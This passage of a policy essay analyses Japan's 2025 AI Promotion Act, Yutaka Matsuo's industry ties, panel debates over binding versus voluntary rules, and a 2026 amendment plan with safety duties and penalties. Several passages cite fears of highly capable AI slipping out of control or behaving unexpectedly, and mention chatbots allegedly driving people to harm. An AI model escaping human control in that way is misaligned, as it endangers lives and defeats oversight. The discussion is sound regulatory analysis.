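Matsuo has connections to companies that the rules affect. His slides for an April 2025 talk, published by the communications ministry, list his SoftBank Group directorship and Japan Deep Learning Association chairmanship next to his government posts. The talk also covered his laboratory's support for AI start-ups.

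A Council member raised the risk of regulatory capture in general terms at the meeting of 22 May 2024, where Matsuo presented slides on generative AI's industrial potential. Regulatory capture occurs when people who make or enforce rules come to serve the industry they regulate.

The concern is reasonable in Matsuo's case. A company director has a duty to that company, and the SoftBank group includes SB Intuitions, which develops large language models. Legal obligations on developers of such models could have cost the group money. Start-ups with links to his laboratory might also prefer lighter rules. These interests remain even when they are disclosed.

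Having these ties does not show that Matsuo acted on them. He already held both posts in May 2024, when his Council's members backed the officials' paper that contemplated a law for high-risk developers, so something other than the ties must have changed by December. Companies also did not all have an interest in fewer rules, as Microsoft's licensing proposal showed. Many people with no connection to SoftBank reached the same conclusions as Matsuo.

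However, the published minutes do not show whether Matsuo argued for dropping the developer duties, argued against it or simply accepted a draft that officials gave him.

### After the risks changed

The review of the Act that began in October 2026 also tests his position. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), the working group on AI rules is part of the Expert Panel that Matsuo chairs, but he is not one of the working group's seven members. The working group's chair is George Shishido, the legal scholar who gave evidence at the Study Group's first hearing. Five of the other members had served on the Expert Panel or another of the government's AI panels.

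Much of the working group's draft outline of 18 November resembled Matsuo's speech of December 2024. 日本時事新聞 reported that the group saw no need to change the basic policy of promoting AI, thought it wrong to regulate AI development and use as such, and left most risks to existing laws and guidelines. The group differed from Matsuo on the most capable models. In 2024 he had proposed handling large general-purpose AI, among other things, through guidelines, investigations and monitoring, but the group now wanted legal duties for companies that provide such systems. Kyodo reported that by 29 November the government had settled its outline of the amendment, which was intended partly to address the threat of AI slipping out of control. Loss of control was the only danger for which the panels' table of risks had listed no existing law.

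The outline is the working group's work, so we can't tell from it whether Matsuo has changed his mind. His earlier argument is compatible with the change, since he defended the 2025 scheme as a way to respond quickly when the technology changed. Akihisa Shiozaki, whom Matsuo's timeline lists as a member of the ruling party's original AI team, opened the working group's first meeting as a vice-minister at the Cabinet Office. He told the members that debating whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. Matsuo had said something similar when praising a scheme without penalties, but the review Shiozaki was opening proposed to add them.

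## The case for binding rules and the evidence since the Act took effect

The review that proposed those penalties revived arguments some members of Matsuo's panels had made before the Act existed. The minutes show fairly well what these members wanted and why.

### Protecting people first

According to the minutes of the joint meeting of February 2025, one member argued that innovation and regulation do not necessarily conflict, and that where they do, the state's basic duty to protect lives, property and rights can outweigh short-term innovation. Another, more practical argument at the meeting was that one serious accident could suddenly make the public afraid of AI and unwilling to use it. Matsuo had likewise told Kishida that safety helps adoption. But concern about a backlash may also lead people to want safety measures that companies cannot ignore.

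Fraud was the most concrete worry. According to the minutes, a member in December 2024 described investment scams that used deepfakes on social media, fake online shops that never delivered, and phishing driven by AI. The member said the technology was moving faster than the law and wanted strict legal rules. But fraud is already a crime, and another participant had pointed out at the August 2024 meeting that people can commit it without AI. Those points are a weaker answer to a request, made at the same meeting, for better remedies for victims and technology that helps people tell real information from false.

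The most detailed criticism concerned hiring. Participants said that Japanese companies were copying the American practice of screening applicants with AI, without good evidence that the tools predict anything. In December one member criticized software that claims to read emotions from faces, which the EU has largely banned in workplaces and schools. The member also cited an AI principle of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, under which people harmed by an AI decision should be able to get an explanation and challenge it. Japan had led the work on these principles, but the member doubted that Japanese recruiters followed them.

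This critic's modest first demand was that ministries check whether employers were obeying current law, enforce that law, and propose new rules where they found gaps. Some ministries showed little interest in AI, so the critic wanted the Cabinet Office to push them. The August discussion had gone further, with the argument that AI needed measures of its own because privacy law does not deal with a tool that is simply inaccurate or opaque.

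Creative work was another source of complaints. At a separate meeting of the AI Institutional Study Group on 26 December 2024, a member said that some open-source models could reproduce particular characters and had caused enormous infringements of Japanese rights, according to the group's minutes (2024). The opposition Communist Party has kept up this criticism. In August 2026 a government panel approved draft transparency principles for companies that develop or provide generative AI. *Shimbun Akahata*, the party's newspaper, called the regulation gutted because the principles had no legal force or penalties, and said that they neglected creators' rights. The complaint also applies to the Act's guidelines, although the Act was not its direct target.

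### The opposite worry

Businesses feared that even a law without penalties could become burdensome. During the public consultation, organisations had asked the government to keep investigations and certification reasonable. One Study Group member said that industry was watching the plans for incident reports more closely than anything else. Another expected many questions about how much companies would have to disclose. A third remark was that any duties the government created should be clear and no wider than necessary, so that they did not intimidate researchers and developers.

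Participants at the August meeting noted that AI changes much faster than other products that outside bodies certify, so a certificate might be valid for only a short time. If each country set its own certification standard, a company selling in several countries would have to meet each country's standard.

The burden of the Act depends mostly on how often officials request information and how much they request. A large platform can answer a questionnaire with little effort, but a start-up with ten employees may spend a week on it and may not feel free to ignore a letter from the Cabinet Office.

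### Do companies cooperate without penalties?

The panel member who had seen foreign companies lose interest in guidelines without penalties still thought Japan should use binding rules sparingly, and said the major companies did follow soft law. However, the panel member thought the state should be able to compel the disclosure of information. The member also wanted certificates or subsidies for companies that made an effort, so that they would not lose out to those that did not.

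That is one person's experience, but others shared the concern. In December a Study Group member said that hard law makes a big difference to foreign companies.

Supporters of the Act had two replies. One member said at the December meeting that if the first law had penalties, everyone would get caught up in the details of each duty, and that it was better to start flexibly and consider the next stage in light of experience. The second reply was the argument Matsuo relayed in June 2025, that officials can look into grey areas more freely when no punishment follows. According to the minutes of that meeting, the member who made this argument was thinking of problems that cut across several statutes, or that Japan had mostly left to private lawsuits.

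Both sides could be right. A law without penalties may lead officials to ask more questions and companies to answer fewer of them.

Two early cases involved foreign companies. In one, OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 at the end of September 2025, and users soon made clips of famous anime characters. Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister responsible for AI, told reporters on 10 October that the Cabinet Office had asked OpenAI to avoid anything that might infringe copyright. Digital minister Taira hoped the company would act voluntarily and said the government could otherwise use the AI Promotion Act. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised on 3 October to give rights holders more control over the use of their characters, in a system closer to opt-in.

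In January 2026, users were getting X's chatbot Grok to digitally undress people in photographs, and the government approached the company. Kimi Onoda, by then the minister for AI strategy, said on 16 January that the Cabinet Office had asked X for improvements and that the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if none came. X had just announced limits on such edits to pictures of real people.

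Both companies changed their products, so a request without a penalty may still have some effect. But both also faced pressure from outside Japan. American rights holders were complaining about Sora 2. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, and Britain's online safety regulator, which can impose heavy fines, had opened an investigation. It is hard to know what either company would have done if only Japan had asked.

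The best evidence on cooperation comes from the government's own review. In its outline of 18 November 2026, the working group on AI rules wrote that the government had carried out investigations under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated, 日本時事新聞 reported. The group did not name the businesses or say which investigations they had refused to help with, so we can't tell whether they were foreign or how common refusal is. Still, businesses' cooperation, the Act's main source of information, had failed in at least some cases within about 17 months.

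Members had been more cautious at the group's first meeting on 28 October. According to 日本時事新聞, one said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some places and not in others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Members also pointed to a limit in Article 16's wording. It provides for the analysis of cases in which someone's rights have already been harmed, so it is unclear whether officials can use it to request a report when they only fear harm. Waiting until harm has occurred could be too late if a model might help someone build a weapon.

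### Do sector laws cover the harms?

In December 2024, a business representative argued for sector laws, saying the government should start with existing law and guidelines, identify the risks they miss in each industry, and only then debate binding rules. This approach has a clear advantage, because the health ministry knows more about medical devices than a new AI regulator would. It also keeps companies from answering to two authorities over the same product.

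It works less well where no regulator is responsible or where the victim does not know anything has happened. The hiring tool described earlier is one example, because the law forbids discrimination against women but not against people who have been out of work for a year.

Consumer protection has a similar gap. On 26 November 2026 a panel of the Consumer Commission, an advisory body in the Cabinet Office, discussed an outline of its report on AI. According to 日本時事新聞, the outline focused on how AI influences people's decisions and called for preventive measures that do not depend on consumers realising they have been harmed. If an AI shopping assistant steers someone towards a worse deal, that person may never complain, because the advice looked helpful.

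Sector laws also mostly apply when AI is used. Members of the working group noted that nobody regulates models while companies are developing and experimenting with them. In 2024, when the Study Group discussed the gap in the law on artificial general intelligence, a member mentioned foreign court cases over whether chatbots had driven people to suicide or violence. Another warned that AI might look completely different in three years and that the law might not cover the new risks.

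People in Japan, as well as abroad, have raised concerns about losing control of AI. The government set up the working group partly because it feared that highly capable AI could behave unexpectedly and put lives in serious danger. The news agency Kyodo reported that the planned amendment would cover both companies that develop such AI and those that operate it.

Liability is a further gap. According to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026), current law does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible when an AI agent buys something the user did not want or fails to cancel a hotel booking. Osamu Sudo had asked Matsuo's panel for clear liability rules in September 2024. Another government panel, on AI liability, held its first meeting at the Digital Agency on 24 November 2026. George Shishido, who also leads the working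 group on AI rules, chairs the 12-expert panel, which aims to report as early as June 2027.

The panel's other subject is how much work AI may do in professions that the law reserves for licensed people, 日本時事新聞 reported. The panel planned to meet again on 3 December and settle its basic approach to regulation by the end of the year. It may well loosen the law on licensed work, since rules that reserve a job for qualified people can exclude capable AI systems as well as bad ones.

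On the sector-law question, the working group saw a strong need for binding rules only where a system exceeds a certain level of capability and the risk belongs to a short list. One member warned against using AI law to address every risk, and the group later called a single law for all AI risks inappropriate. Its plan would therefore do little for the rejected job applicant or the consumer steered by an AI assistant.

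### Does a light law raise AI use and investment?

Japanese use of AI was already growing fast before the Act. In the communications ministry's surveys, the share of individuals who had used generative AI rose from 9.1% in fiscal 2023, the figure Matsuo's panels had cited, to 26.7% in fiscal 2024. The share of companies using it in their work rose from about 47% to 55%. Fiscal 2024 ended in March 2025, two months before the Diet passed the law.

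Whether Japan was catching up depends on the measure. In the later survey, 68.8% of Americans and 81.2% of people in China had used generative AI. Japan's gap with the United States had widened from 37 percentage points to 42. But Americans were now less than three times as likely as Japanese people to have used it, down from about five times.

None of this growth can be an effect of the Act. Later figures will not easily show its effect either. The Act has been fully in force only since September 2025, and over the same period AI systems became much more capable, companies abroad invested heavily and the Japanese government launched its own spending plans. Nobody can observe how Japan would have done with a stricter law, or with none. The government acknowledged in the revised AI Basic Plan that Japan had fallen further behind by 2025, but this is weak evidence about the Act, which was fully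 in force for only four months of that year.

A better test would be to survey companies about why they hold back. If Matsuo is right that unclear law stops them, fewer should cite legal doubt after the government clarifies a rule. One Study Group member said in December 2024 that clearer interpretation, as with copyright law, can improve conditions for business.

The government's own work suggests other statutes may matter more. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* (2026) reports that the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council began discussing rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles in November 2026, aiming to finalise its recommendations around May 2027. If rules like these are what hold AI back, a penalty for a few developers of the most capable models would make little difference to most Japanese companies.

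### The plan to amend the Act

The proposed amendment is narrower than most of the critics wanted. The working group's November outline had five parts:

- a duty to take safety measures;
- a duty to report serious harm, and to answer when the government asks for a report;
- a power for the government to recommend measures and then order them;
- penalties for breaking the reporting duty or an order;
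- a larger role for the AI Safety Institute.

The group called its penalties "indirect" because weak safeguards alone would not incur one. Part of the argument for the 2025 Act would therefore still hold, since officials could point out a problem without accusing anyone of an offence. At the October meeting, however, some members had also raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct punishment where public safety was at stake.

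The duties would apply to any provider, wherever it is based, whose AI could play a central part in serious harm and has a certain amount of use in Japan. The group considered exempting specialised, low-risk services. It also advised caution about placing the same duties on companies that only build someone else's model into their products.

Jiji Press linked the draft bill of 27 November to the rise in AI-enabled cyberattacks and reported that officials apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The government wanted to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet. Jiji gave no amounts for the penalties. Faisal (2026) reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey an order and prison terms of up to a year for individuals in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on the technology site Paktechstan. The article also mentioned on-site inspections,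 which the 2025 Act does not allow.

If those figures are right, the largest developers could easily afford the fine, whereas the EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. Even so, the threat of prison is harder to treat as a business expense, and a formal order would put a company's refusal on record.

The working group heard from six developers on 11 November, and not all of them opposed binding rules. Anthropic's Japanese arm said voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. It proposed binding duties to report serious incidents and to publish or submit a risk report every six months, and wanted other countries to accept the same evaluations and reports. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before a product's release.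 It wanted incident reporting limited to cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan.

SB Intuitions, the SoftBank group's model developer, asked the government to demand no more information than it needed and to protect trade secrets. It also wanted the rules to work as well against foreign services as against domestic ones, since otherwise companies in Japan would bear the cost of safety.

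These companies have their own interests. Anthropic already faces rules in the EU and California, so similar duties in Japan would add relatively little to its costs and might burden smaller rivals more. Still, its position counts against the claim that binding rules would necessarily drive leading developers away from Japan.

Much of the plan revives the developer duties that officials proposed in May 2024 and the Interim Report dropped. One old difficulty has also returned, as the outline set no threshold for capability. At the first meeting, a member had argued that the government should measure what a model can do as well as computing power, because developers would need less and less computing power.

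Enforcement abroad is the other unsolved problem. Kyodo reported in mid-November that the government wanted to be able to act against malicious companies that refuse to discuss a problem, and that protecting Japanese users would be difficult if the rules covered American developers. Working group members also raised the case of freely downloadable models whose developer nobody can identify, which would leave the government with no company to question or fine.
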